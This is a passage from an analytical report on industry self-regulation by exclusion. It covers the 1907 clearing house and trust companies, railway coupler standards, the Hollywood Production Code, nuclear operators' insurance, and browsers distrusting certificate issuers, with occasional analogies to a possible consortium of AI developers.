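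On 24 October a group of national banks promised $25 million to keep the exchange open. Two days later the clearing house began to issue loan certificates, and its members restricted cash withdrawals. The clearing house issued more than $110 million in certificates over the next three weeks. Cash reserves at the city's national banks fell from $218.8 million in late August to $177 million in early December.

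The panic also spread through the deposits that banks across the country kept with one another, as Jaremski and Wheelock show in *Interbank Networks and the Interregional Transmission of Financial Crises*. Industrial output fell by 17 percent in 1908, although a recession had begun before the panic.

The excluded trust companies suffered more than the clearing house's members. Between August and December 1907, the trusts lost over 36 percent of their deposits, while deposits at the national banks rose. That February, James Stillman, the president of National City Bank, had already written that if his bank had money to lend when trusts suspended payment, it would have "all the business we want for many years".

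Some economists think this is how the sanction worked. In a model by McAndrews and Roberds, which Moen and Tallman discuss, outsiders hold few reserves and would eventually drive the more cautious members out of business. The clearing house cannot fine them, but an occasional panic punishes them by forcing them to shrink or close. Moen and Tallman think this describes the earlier arrangement fairly well, but that by 1907 the trusts had become too large for it to work. The members could not let them fail without endangering themselves, so exclusion was a poor threat. The clearing house refused to lend to the Knickerbocker on Monday, and by Wednesday Morgan was sending money to the next trust in trouble.

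### Whether admitting the trusts would have been safer

Tallman and Moen are not sure that admitting the trusts to the clearing house would have saved them. The trusts held riskier assets than the banks did, and a promise of emergency loans would not have removed the profit in holding them. If the clearing house had admitted trusts with 5 percent in cash, banks that held 25 percent would have had to support them in a panic and share any losses on the certificates. Other members might also have asked why they should keep holding so much cash.

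Much depends on whether the trusts were insolvent or merely short of cash. Strong judged the Trust Company of America to be sound. The Knickerbocker reopened in March 1908, but only after investors put in $2.4 million of new capital. Frydman and Hilt, in *The Panic of 1907*, find that the runs came partly from depositors' mistaken fears that their trusts were involved in the scandal. A well-informed lender might have kept these firms open.

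The best comparison with New York is Chicago, where the larger trusts were full members of the clearing house and trust presidents held three of the six seats on the committee that ran it. The clearing house had considered a reserve rule like New York's and never adopted one, but in 1905 it had created the post of bank examiner to inspect members' books. During the panic, demand deposits fell by 6 percent at Chicago's trusts and 7 percent at its national banks, and no bank or trust failed there. *Clearinghouse Membership and Deposit Contraction during the Panic of 1907* (Moen and Tallman, 2000) studied both cities and found that members lost a smaller share of their demand deposits than non-members.

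This comparison covers only two cities, and they differed in other ways. Heinze and Morse did their banking in New York. Lending there was also more closely tied to the stock market, but this was as true of New York's banks as of its trusts, so it cannot explain why the trusts fared so much worse than the banks. Most seriously, Chicago's trusts generally held more cash than New York's, so their record does not show that a clearing house could safely have admitted trusts that held as little cash as New York's did.

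An earlier Chicago case comes closer to isolating the effect of exclusion. When the Atlas National Bank closed in December 1896, the clearing-house members put up about $600,000 to pay its depositors. They excluded a savings bank with the same directors from this help. The savings bank had a good reputation, but its depositors ran on it, and it was in receivership within a month. The failure of Atlas, its parent, would have alarmed depositors anyway, so exclusion was not the only cause.

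On balance, the evidence favours admitting firms like the trusts and inspecting them closely. Chicago's examiner could go through a member's books in detail, so its oversight was not lax. New York had examinations and weekly statements under the rules of 1899, but gave them up in most cases when it imposed a reserve requirement that the trusts could escape by leaving. As a result, the clearing house lacked the information it needed on 21 October, when it had a day to decide whether a large firm was worth saving. The requirement did not make the trusts risky, because they had held little cash all along. A group of AI developers that set a demanding standard could likewise end up without information about the firms that stayed outside.

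The New York Clearing House readmitted trusts in May 1911. By then many of its leading bankers no longer believed a voluntary association was enough. Stillman had told the banker Paul Warburg in 1903 to leave the system alone, but in the middle of the 1907 panic he asked Warburg for his paper on a central bank. New York bankers later helped draft a reform plan whose first version would have forced state banks and trusts to join a national reserve system. When Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, it left membership optional for them.

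## Refusing to carry, show or insure: railways, films and nuclear plants

New York's trust companies could leave the clearing house because they needed little from it. Railways of the same period depended on one another, since no single line reached every place its customers sent goods. For decades, they refused to accept one another's badly maintained freight cars at junctions. Yet when their car managers agreed on a safer coupler in 1887, few railways fitted it until Congress made it compulsory. The Hollywood studios later kept films that broke a moral code out of their cinemas, and the companies that run American nuclear plants made their insurance depend on membership of a safety institute.

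### Freight cars at the junction

The United States had more than 1,100 railway companies in 1880, according to *Interchanging Parts* (Glock, 2024). Just after the Civil War, many companies' cars still stopped where their own tracks ended, and workers had to move the freight into the next company's cars. Railways then began letting loaded cars continue onto one another's lines, a practice they called *interchange*. The railway where the journey began collected the customer's payment and paid each later line a fee, often 1.5 cents for every mile a car travelled.

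Managers of railway cars formed the Master Car Builders' Association in 1867, and it wrote rules for the cars' condition. Under its rules of June 1884, a railway could post an inspector at a junction and refuse any car that was not in good running order. The rules listed the defects that justified a refusal, including a cracked wheel, a wheel flange less than an inch thick, brakes in poor condition and a leaking roof on a grain car. Most of these were easy to check with a ruler or a careful look, so inspectors from two railways would usually agree. When they did not, their superiors had to settle the matter at once.

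The rules also kept slightly damaged cars moving. If a defect was not dangerous, an inspector could attach a card under the car that listed the damage and committed his railway to taking the car back in that state. This prevented later arguments over who had damaged it. A railway could also refuse a car that came back with unauthorised design changes. A railway that wrecked another company's car could rebuild it or pay for it according to a price list, which valued a large box car at $500, less 6 percent a year for age. According to a railway mechanic cited by Glock, by the early twentieth century inspectors at most large junctions examined every car in a special yard.

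When a railway refused a car, the delivering railway had to repair it on the spot, or unload it and find another, while the customer waited. The system held because the receiving railway had its own reasons to refuse a defective car. A cracked wheel could derail its train, and once it had accepted a car it had to pay for any damage the car suffered on its line. The Boston banks' boycott of country notes in 1803 had failed because brokers could make money by handling the notes, but few railways stood to make money by accepting a defective car.

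### Why the coupler standard spread so slowly

Most freight cars in the 1880s had link-and-pin couplers. A brakeman stood between two cars as they rolled together, guided an iron link into place and dropped a pin through it. If he mistimed it, the cars could crush his hand or kill him. McDonald (1993) reports in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that railwaymen often judged a colleague's experience by the number of fingers he had lost.

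Eli Janney, a clerk in a Virginia dry goods store, patented a safer coupler in 1873. When two cars met, their couplers gripped each other like hooked hands, so nobody had to stand between the cars. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it in 1876 for passenger cars, which rarely ran on other companies' lines (*The Strongest Handshake In The World*, Invention & Technology, 2006). It left the old couplers on its 13,697 freight cars, which often did.

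The Master Car Builders' Association discussed couplers year after year without choosing one. Inventors had patented thousands of designs, and no manager wanted to pay for the wrong one. Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reported that the association thought "a waiting policy" was best, although New York, Massachusetts and Michigan had already passed laws requiring safety couplers. The association began serious tests in 1885, and in 1887 it adopted the Janney type as its standard. The next year the firm that made Janney's coupler gave up part of its patent rights so that other firms could make compatible couplers without paying for a licence. Still, fewer than one in ten of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers by 1888.

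Part of the delay arose because a brakeman could stay out of the gap between two cars only if both had the new coupler. If trains mixed cars at random, only one pair in a hundred would couple automatically when a tenth of all cars had it, and one in four when half did. The railway economist Arthur Wellington wrote in 1887 that an automatic coupler would bring no real benefit "until it had come into almost universal use". ASME, the American engineering society that quotes him, adds that around 1890 many large railways had between 17 and 45 percent of their cars away on other lines. Many of the new couplers a railway paid for would therefore have protected other companies' brakemen.

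But railways could solve problems of this kind when they benefited from doing so. Over two days in 1886, the southern lines changed the width of 13,000 miles of track to match the North's. In 1902 the railways agreed to charge one another by the day for keeping borrowed cars, and they doubled the charge from 25 to 50 cents during the car shortage of 1906 and 1907. Both measures cost money and required joint action, but the matching track brought the railways more traffic and the daily charge got their cars back sooner.

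The coupler mainly benefited brakemen. A railway could often avoid paying for a brakeman's injury by arguing that he had accepted the risks of his job, and replacing him cost less than refitting the cars. Railway lobbyists put the price of couplers and air brakes at $25 million to $30 million, or roughly $25 to $30 a car.

The association did not use its strongest sanction to promote the coupler. Its 1884 list of defects included couplings in bad order but not couplings of an old design, and the 1887 standard was only a recommendation. A railway that enforced the standard alone in 1888 would have had to turn away about nine cars in ten, along with the freight in them. The more firms fall short of a standard, the more business the others lose by excluding them.

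The members could have set a date several years ahead after which they would all refuse the old couplers. They probably could not have kept such a promise. They were middle managers who bought and repaired cars on limited budgets, and their superiors had shown little interest in paying.

### What the law of 1893 added

By the late 1880s several states had passed conflicting railway safety laws. In 1888 the state railway commissioners asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, to look into national rules for couplers and brakes. President Benjamin Harrison then called for a law in three successive annual messages, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *President Benjamin Harrison (1889-1893)*. He compared the danger trainmen faced to that of "a soldier in time of war". The railways generally opposed regulation because of its cost, although some people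 in the industry preferred one federal law to many state ones.

The U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* (1893), better known as the Safety Appliance Act, gave railways until 1 January 1898 to fit their cars with automatic couplers. After that date, a railway engaged in trade between states could not legally haul a car without them or let anyone else haul one on its line. The penalty was $100 per violation.

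This wording made a railway liable for any old car it accepted from a neighbour. Congress had in effect ordered every railway to refuse such cars at the junction, so a railway could no longer win business by continuing to accept them.

Brakes had posed a similar problem. Usselman (1984) identifies the interchange of cars among many companies as one of the obstacles to air brakes on freight trains. But the act treated brakes differently. A railway that had fitted enough of its own cars with power brakes could lawfully refuse cars without them, but it did not have to. The act also gave the industry a role in setting standards by authorising the American Railway Association to propose a standard height for *drawbars*, the bars that hold the couplers. The Interstate Commerce Commission adopted the association's figure in June 1893.

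Even the federal government could not exclude the old cars on schedule. Only 68 percent of cars had safety couplers by the middle of 1898, and the commission postponed full enforcement until August 1900. The Federal Railroad Administration, today's safety regulator, explains that the railways had fallen on hard times and could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service. The share of rolling stock with automatic couplers eventually rose from less than 8 percent in 1889 to 99.3 percent in 1910, according to Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*.

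McDonald gives the number of trainmen killed or injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. The last column shows the number of injuries divided by the number of trainmen at work.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 35 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 20 |
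| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11 |

The law does not explain the whole decline. Injuries fell by more than a third between 1893 and 1894, too soon for the railways to have refitted most of their cars, and a depression had reduced traffic. On the other hand, companies probably reported accidents more fully in later years, which would hide some of the improvement. Coupling accidents' share of all injuries is a better measure. Invention & Technology reports that it fell from 32 percent to 9 percent by 1900 and 4 percent by 1902. The depression would have reduced other kinds of accident too, so it cannot easily explain this fall.

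The act also left a gap, because it covered only cars and engines that were moving interstate traffic. A railway could therefore argue that a particular car fell outside the act. Congress closed much of this gap in 1903 by extending the rules to all vehicles on lines that carried interstate trade.

### The seal on every film

In the 1930s the five largest Hollywood studios made films and owned cinemas. They had interests in only about 17 percent of American cinemas, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948). But in cities of more than 100,000 people they were connected with at least 70 percent of the cinemas that showed new films first. A film that could not play there missed its most profitable audience and the publicity that helped sell it in smaller towns.

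The standard was the Production Code, which the studios' trade association adopted in 1930. It contained general principles and rules on subjects such as crime, brutality, sex, costume and religion. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* describes the Code as advisory at first. In 1934, under pressure from outside critics, above all the Catholic Church, the association created the Production Code Administration and put Joseph Breen in charge. Members agreed to release no film without the new office's seal, and any member that broke the agreement faced a $25,000 fine.

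Historians disagree about how much changed in 1934. The usual story is that the studios ignored the Code until Breen arrived. *The Production Code and the Hays Office* points out that this story came largely from the memoirs of Will Hays, the head of the trade association, and an admiring book by Raymond Moley. Both men had reason to present 1934 as a rescue, so the Code may have had more influence before then than they acknowledged.

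Breen's office could detect violations more easily than a bank examiner could, because a studio could hardly hide a breach that it planned to show to millions of people. The office read the scripts, then watched each film before the laboratory made copies for cinemas. It told the producer in writing which parts broke the Code, and the producer had to change them or win an appeal before releasing the film. In 1934 the office had brief nude scenes cut from the master negative of *Tarzan and His Mate*, according to Wikipedia's *Film censorship in the United States*.

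The film rules were much vaguer than the railways' limit for a wheel flange. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a comedy treated adultery too lightly. The studios avoided prolonged disputes by giving the first decision to a single office, whose seal any cinema manager could look for.

Losing access to the big-city cinemas probably deterred producers far more than the $25,000 fine. A major film often cost several hundred thousand dollars to make, so a studio that expected a hit could have afforded the fine. Independent producers had no cinemas of their own, so they had to satisfy Breen's office to get their films into the big-city ones.

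Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* shows that this loss was serious but did not always ruin a film. A dispute with Breen's office, which came to centre on the film's advertising, kept it out of most cinemas for years. Hughes gave it a wide release in 1946 without the office's approval, and it drew large audiences even though the studios still owned their cinemas. Few other producers had his money or his gift for publicity.

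The studios had good reasons to support the system. Several states and cities had their own censors, who could ban a film or demand cuts after the studio had paid for the copies. A scandal over one company's film could also lead to boycotts or new laws that hurt the others. So a studio that refused to show an unapproved film gave up some ticket sales but protected the rest of its business.

### The Paramount ruling and *The Moon Is Blue*

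In the Paramount case, the federal government sued the studios over their control of cinemas, not over the Production Code. In 1948 the Supreme Court upheld findings that the studios had conspired to fix ticket prices and restrain competition, but it sent the question of who should own the cinemas back to a lower court. Over the following decade the five studios separated from their cinemas, mostly through settlements with the government.

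The separation removed the Code's main sanction. A cinema company that made no films had much less reason to worry about the industry's reputation in Washington or with the bishops. It wanted films that would fill seats, and television was taking away its customers.

In 1953 the director Otto Preminger made *The Moon Is Blue*, a romantic comedy whose characters used words such as "virgin" and "seduce". The Code office objected to this vocabulary. It also complained of "an unacceptably light attitude towards seduction, illicit sex, chastity, and virginity", according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Eeek! A Virgin! The Film "The Moon is Blue" Premiers*. Preminger refused to change the film, and United Artists released it without a seal. According to TCM's *The Moon Is Blue*, United Artists was the first major studio to defy the Code in this way.

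United Artists was well placed to try because it distributed films but did not own a chain of cinemas. It also limited its risk by opening the film in a few cities and releasing it nationwide only after it had done well there. Boston, Kansas, Ohio and Maryland banned the film, and the Catholic Legion of Decency condemned it, but it still made money. Its success encouraged Preminger to challenge the Code with other films. The association kept the Code until 1968, then replaced it with age ratings.

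TCM says the controversy was enough to make *The Outlaw* a success. If so, refusing the film a seal helped to advertise it, and its success is weak evidence that an unapproved film without a scandal would have done as well. The Master Car Builders ran no such risk when they turned away a car with a cracked wheel. The Paramount ruling, changing tastes and shrinking cinema audiences all weakened the Code at about the same time, and one film's success is not enough to tell which mattered most. It does suggest that public demand could weaken the sanction even before the studios lost their cinemas.

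### Nuclear operators and their insurer

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American reactors saw that one operator's mistakes could threaten them all, and before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

The institute writes standards for operating a plant and sends teams to check whether plants meet them. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators. They spend about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and looking for weaknesses in training, maintenance and management. The institute then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it has shown them to the heads of the member companies at closed meetings, where executives whose plants did badly had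 to hear this in front of their peers.

An excluded operator would lose its property insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. By most accounts, NEIL insures only members of the institute and considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums.

An operator that lost this cover would struggle to replace it. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of commercial insurers, takes on some of NEIL's risk by reinsuring part of its property cover for the entire American reactor fleet, and does not offer operators a separate alternative. Federal licences also require a reactor's owner to take reasonable steps to insure the cost of stabilising and cleaning up the site after an accident, or to show that it could pay in some other way. A very large company might be able to pay without insurance, but a smaller one probably could not.

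NEIL's owners have a direct interest in how well other members run their plants, because members' money pays for the losses. NEIL aims to keep enough to pay for two losses at the full limit of its policies (NEIL, 2025). Operators also share the cost of harm to the public, which federal rules treat separately. Those rules, published online as the eCFR, set out how reactor owners must prove that they can pay such claims. If an accident exhausts the plant's own liability insurance, every reactor operator may have to pay a *retrospective premium*, a charge that falls due after the accident. In a report to Congress, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined how heavy a burden larger retrospective premiums would be.

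No operator is known to have lost its NEIL cover because the institute expelled it. The threat may be so strong that no operator has tested it, or the members might never carry it out. Peach Bottom gives some reason to think they wouldn't.

### The Peach Bottom plant

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 the institute found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems "longstanding". Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group critical of the industry, quotes the institute's words in a chronology. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

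The institute had found the problems early, but it could not make the company's managers fix them, and it did not expel the company. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 the institute's president sent the company's directors a severe criticism of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The plant did not restart until 1989.

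In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the institute, Joseph Rees argues that it depended on the regulator. Shame and advice from colleagues moved most executives, but a stubborn company could ignore them until the NRC used its power to close the plant. In his view, the institute's members accepted private inspection partly because they knew the NRC would impose more rules on everyone if they failed to control their weakest operators.

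Peach Bottom fits Rees's argument well, since a single federal order achieved more than years of private criticism. But the institute never tried exclusion, so the case does not show that it would have failed. Threatening the company's insurance in 1985 might have got the directors' attention two years sooner.

The institute had reasons not to expel a member. Expulsion would have left a troubled reactor without its usual insurance and without the institute's inspectors. The New York Clearing House had lost oversight of the trust companies in much the same way when it drove them out in 1903. The operators also share the costs and the public blame for an accident, so one at an outsider's reactor could hurt them as badly as one at a member's.

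American reactors ran better in the years that followed. Around 1980 they produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have made at full power all year, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90 percent. The institute probably helped, but the NRC had also tightened its rules, and competition in electricity markets had given owners a strong reason to keep their plants running. Every operator belonged to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

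### Who pays when a firm breaks the standard

In all these industries, refusals lasted longest where the firm that refused would otherwise have suffered from the breach. A railway risked its own train when it accepted a cracked wheel, and NEIL risks its members' money when it insures a badly run reactor. After the Paramount ruling, a cinema company could earn money from an unapproved film while the studios faced the bishops' anger. Brakemen suffered most from the old couplers, but they had no say in which cars their employers accepted.

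The availability of substitutes also mattered, but it does not explain every case. Independent cinemas gave *The Moon Is Blue* another route to the public, whereas a nuclear operator has almost nowhere else to buy insurance. Yet the railways could keep a car from reaching its destination by refusing to carry it, and they still did not use this power to spread the safer coupler.

Government affected each outcome differently. Congress supplied the deadline and penalties that the Master Car Builders lacked. The NRC can close a plant that ignores the institute. In the film industry, a competition case unrelated to the Code took away the cinemas that the Code's enforcement relied on. A consortium may therefore lose its main sanction because its members broke the law in another part of their business.

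AI developers would face the same problem that railways had with couplers if accidents mostly hurt people outside the industry. Members would then bear the cost of refusing a careless firm and receive little of the benefit. They would have a stronger motive to refuse if one developer's accident drove away the others' customers or brought stricter regulation on them all, as nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island.

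## How browser makers exclude certificate issuers

Browser makers have several times set a date after which they would refuse a particular issuer's certificates, whereas the railways never set a date for refusing cars with old couplers. Some of those issuers soon went out of business.

### What a certificate does

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser must verify that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's computer sends a *certificate*, a file that ties the website's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a *certificate authority*, or issuer, digitally signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the website.

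Each browser relies on a *root store*, a list of issuers whose signatures it accepts. The list holds each issuer's *root certificate*. Issuers usually sign website certificates with an intermediate certificate that the root has signed, so the browser follows the chain of signatures back to the root. If the chain doesn't end at a root on the list, the browser shows a warning instead of the page. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, keep the main lists.

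Anyone can make a certificate with free software, but websites pay for one that browsers accept. An issuer outside the main root stores therefore has almost nothing to sell them.

An issuer on the list can vouch for any website, including sites that never asked it to, so a break-in at one careless issuer can expose the visitors of every site. A browser's list covered about 600 issuers in 2011, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

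### Common rules and separate decisions

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of issuers and browser makers, writes the common rules, called the Baseline Requirements. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every issuer in Chrome's root store to follow them, and adds that no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions. Browser makers can also set their own stricter rules.

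Outside auditors examine each issuer at least once a year, and Google can ask for extra audits. These audits can miss a lot. DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, had passed its yearly audits before hackers broke into it in 2011. Investigators then found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus software.

Public logs catch errors that auditors miss. Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2020) explain in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* that wrongly issued certificates led Google to build and enforce this logging system. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required issuers to log a preliminary copy of each certificate before issuing the certificate itself. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered.

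An issuer that breaks a rule, however minor the fault, must publish a report in Mozilla's public bug tracker. It often must also cancel the faulty certificates by a deadline. If it misses the deadline, it must file a second report. *Firmaprofesional* (2026), a report by a user named clopez, is typical. It begins with the date and time, to the minute, when Google told the issuer Firmaprofesional that some of its intermediate certificates broke a Chrome rule.

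Each browser maker, not the forum, decides which issuers its browser trusts. Google's policy, for example, leaves the decision for Chrome to Google's "sole discretion". In 2022 Microsoft stopped trusting new certificates from the issuer TrustCor as of 1 November, and Mozilla did so as of 30 November, according to gHacks' *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor root certificates in their browsers* (2022). Making these decisions separately may also matter in competition law.

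A browser maker that withdraws trust usually sets a cut-off date. Certificates issued before that date keep working until they expire, so websites have time to find another issuer. An issuer might evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates, and Mozilla warned that it would remove TrustCor's roots early if it found any backdated ones. Chrome avoids the problem by using the public log's date stamp.

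An excluded issuer can apply again. Google's policy requires applicants to have passed a full audit and to use root keys less than five years old. A buyer of an issuer's business cannot assume that it will inherit the browser's trust.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a small issuer whose customers included many Dutch government websites. Hackers left traces from as early as 17 June 2011. They issued 531 false certificates for 344 website names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Someone then used false certificates to read private email, mostly in Iran, and may have reached about 300,000 Gmail accounts.

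Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for withdrawing trust from DigiNotar. The company had found and cancelled some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own website. Attackers were already using the certificates. DigiNotar also had no complete record of what the attackers had issued, so nobody could block the false certificates one by one.

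Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates at the end of August. *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011), a notice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists separate updates issued by Microsoft, Google and Apple. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued under a government programme. It dropped the exemption within days, after the government audited the company and stopped vouching for those certificates.

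Even with DigiNotar off the list, another trusted issuer could have made browsers accept DigiNotar's certificates again by signing them. Mozilla (2011) prevented this form of leakage on 6 September by marking the certificates as explicitly distrusted.

DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the browser makers acted. The break-in might have ruined it anyway, but once browsers rejected its certificates, it could not sell new ones while it tried to recover.

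### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Symantec was a much larger issuer. Its brands, which included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, had about 17 percent of the market at the end of 2016.

In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. In January 2017 a post on a public mailing list drew attention to other questionable Symantec certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation that followed found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) put the number of improper certificates at more than 30,000, though Google's plan gives no total.

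Google's first proposal, in March 2017, was severe, as Böck (2017) observed at the time in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that from June 2017 Chrome would reject Symantec certificates more than 33 months old, and that by September the limit would fall to 21 months.

After months of public debate, Google settled on a slower plan. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it stopped accepting the rest. In the meantime, Symantec could hand its operations to an independent company whose certificates Chrome would accept. Symantec chose DigiCert, a competitor, and then sold it the whole certificate business instead of building a new system.

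Customers could keep buying the old brands from a company that browsers trusted. In this case exclusion transferred a large business to a new operator, which was probably better for websites than closing it.

### Entrust and the later removals

In 2024, Google decided to exclude the issuer Entrust from Chrome. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, rather than a break-in. DigiCert (2024), a competitor, blamed Entrust's failure to promptly repair the damage from its errors.

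Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates after 11 November 2024, and Mozilla did the same from 1 December. According to Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers*, Entrust had already arranged to sell certificates issued under the roots of another issuer, SSL.com, to spare its customers trouble. Entrust could therefore keep serving them. Google's policy holds an issuer responsible for everything that others do under its roots, so SSL.com, which browsers still trusted, became responsible for the certificates.

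On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would not accept certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan or Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives much the same reasons as Google gave for excluding Entrust. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), an industry commentary published by Unmitigated Risk, treats the announcement as part of a recurring pattern. Entrust's exclusion may have been meant to warn other issuers, but at least two did not change enough to satisfy Google.

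Most removals in 2026 were routine. In April browsers finished removing a group of old DigiCert roots whose retirement the company had announced in 2023. According to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once the root's key is more than 15 years old. In July Google removed three more DigiCert roots because it requires roots in Chrome's list to serve only websites, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026). Counting removed roots would therefore greatly overstate how often browser makers punish issuers.

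The case of eMudhra, an Indian issuer, was an emergency. On 17 October 2026 a researcher showed that he could work out the secret keys behind eight of its intermediate certificates. Such a key should be a number far too large to guess, but all eight were below 256 and one was 4, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm*. Anyone who guessed a key used for website certificates could have forged a certificate for any site.

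Google and Mozilla blocked the eight certificates within hours. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft the next day. Google also decided to remove the root that had signed them. The public logs showed no sign that anyone had forged a certificate, though Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) cautions that this does not rule out every kind of misuse. Old operating systems and household devices might keep accepting the certificates, because browser makers control only their own software.

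### Why one refusal can be enough

In 1803 brokers undid the Boston banks' boycott by handling the notes that the banks refused. A browser maker that keeps accepting an excluded issuer's certificates helps that issuer much less, because a website cannot choose which browsers its visitors use. If an online shop had used a new Entrust certificate, every visitor using Chrome on a computer would have seen a full-page warning, even if all other browsers had accepted the certificate.

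So the maker of a widely used browser can destroy most of a certificate's value even if other browser makers keep trusting its issuer. The maker of a little-used browser has less power, because users may conclude that the browser is broken. But with only four main root stores, browser makers can easily follow one another's decisions, and they often reach similar ones. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from the project behind Chrome, describes the Symantec plan as the result of a consensus across browsers.

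Violations also leave unusually good evidence, because a faulty certificate carries the issuer's digital signature and anyone can compare it with the rules. Poor management is harder to see from outside. Symantec's failure to supervise its partners came to light only after its faulty certificates prompted an investigation. Breaches of an AI safety standard may leave no comparable record.

Websites can usually replace an excluded issuer cheaply. In 2013 one issuer charged $149 for a basic certificate and another $16 for an equivalent one. Competitors are also eager to help customers switch. DigiCert's *The Entrust Distrust Webinar* offered Entrust's customers advice and reminded them that DigiCert had helped thousands of others leave Symantec's old system. The Dutch government had a much harder time in 2011, when browsers rejected DigiNotar's existing certificates almost at once, which disrupted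 the government's online services.

A browser maker loses no sales when it excludes an issuer. Google gave up no payments from Entrust, whereas a railway that refused cars with the old couplers in 1888 would have turned away most of its freight. A browser maker risks annoying its users if websites stop working, which is a good reason to give notice. But a false certificate would deceive those same users, so the browser maker has its own motive to enforce the standard.

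### Power, proportion and size

Ken Dawber, a reader commenting on Mozilla's post about DigiNotar, objected that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner". He thought outside parties should judge such cases, and that another competent issuer could have run DigiNotar in the meantime. Daniel Veditz, replying for Firefox, said that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

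His reply holds for users but much less for issuers and websites, which have to satisfy whichever browsers the public uses. Browser makers can also do much more than punish issuers. From September 2027 Google will accept only two roots from each issuer, which has forced DigiCert to reorganise its certificates. Google publishes some proposals in advance, and its *Moving Forward, Together* says that issuers' comments helped shape its age limit for roots. But Google makes the final decision, and it also issues certificates itself, so some of the firms it judges are its competitors.

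*Certificate Root Stores* (2021) adds that politics and business, as well as ethical principles, influence which issuers each browser maker trusts. The common rules give browser makers plenty of discretion to weigh these factors.

Mozilla went beyond those rules when it excluded TrustCor. Researchers had found that TrustCor shared corporate officers with Measurement Systems, a company that had distributed spyware for Android phones, but nobody produced evidence that TrustCor had issued a false certificate. Mozilla had a reasonable case, since an issuer that turned dishonest could do great harm before anyone noticed. But a judgment about a company's associates is much easier to dispute than a fault in a certificate, and a browser maker with worse motives could use the same reasoning against an innocent issuer.

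Large issuers seem to get gentler treatment. Hackers also obtained false certificates from Comodo in March 2011, and browser makers blocked those certificates but kept Comodo on their lists. Comodo had roughly a quarter of the world market, and ENISA remarked that issuers of that size were arguably "too large to fail". Mozilla, however, said it kept Comodo because the company had reported the attack immediately and contained it. One reader defended this policy, arguing that expelling Comodo would teach issuers to hide their mistakes.

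That argument is persuasive, but Comodo was larger than DigiNotar and more open, so comparing them doesn't show whether size or openness explains the difference in treatment. Symantec is stronger evidence that size matters. Its troubles began in 2015, but Chrome didn't reject the last certificates from its old system until October 2018. Its faults were less urgent than DigiNotar's because no comparable attack was under way, but a small issuer with the same record would probably have had less time.

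Buyers who expect browser makers to spare the largest issuers have a reason to choose those issuers, even careless ones. Cut-off dates should weaken this advantage, because a browser maker can now refuse a large issuer's new certificates without breaking the sites that use its old ones. Cut-off dates help less after a break-in, when some certificates issued before the cut-off may be false.

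## When firms comply and when members keep refusing

When browser makers threaten to exclude a certificate issuer, it can fix its procedures or risk exclusion. Its choice depends on what the fixes would cost, how likely the browser makers are to carry out the threat, and how much business it would lose if they did. Banks with small reserves and railways with worn wheels faced much the same choice.

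### The firm's choice

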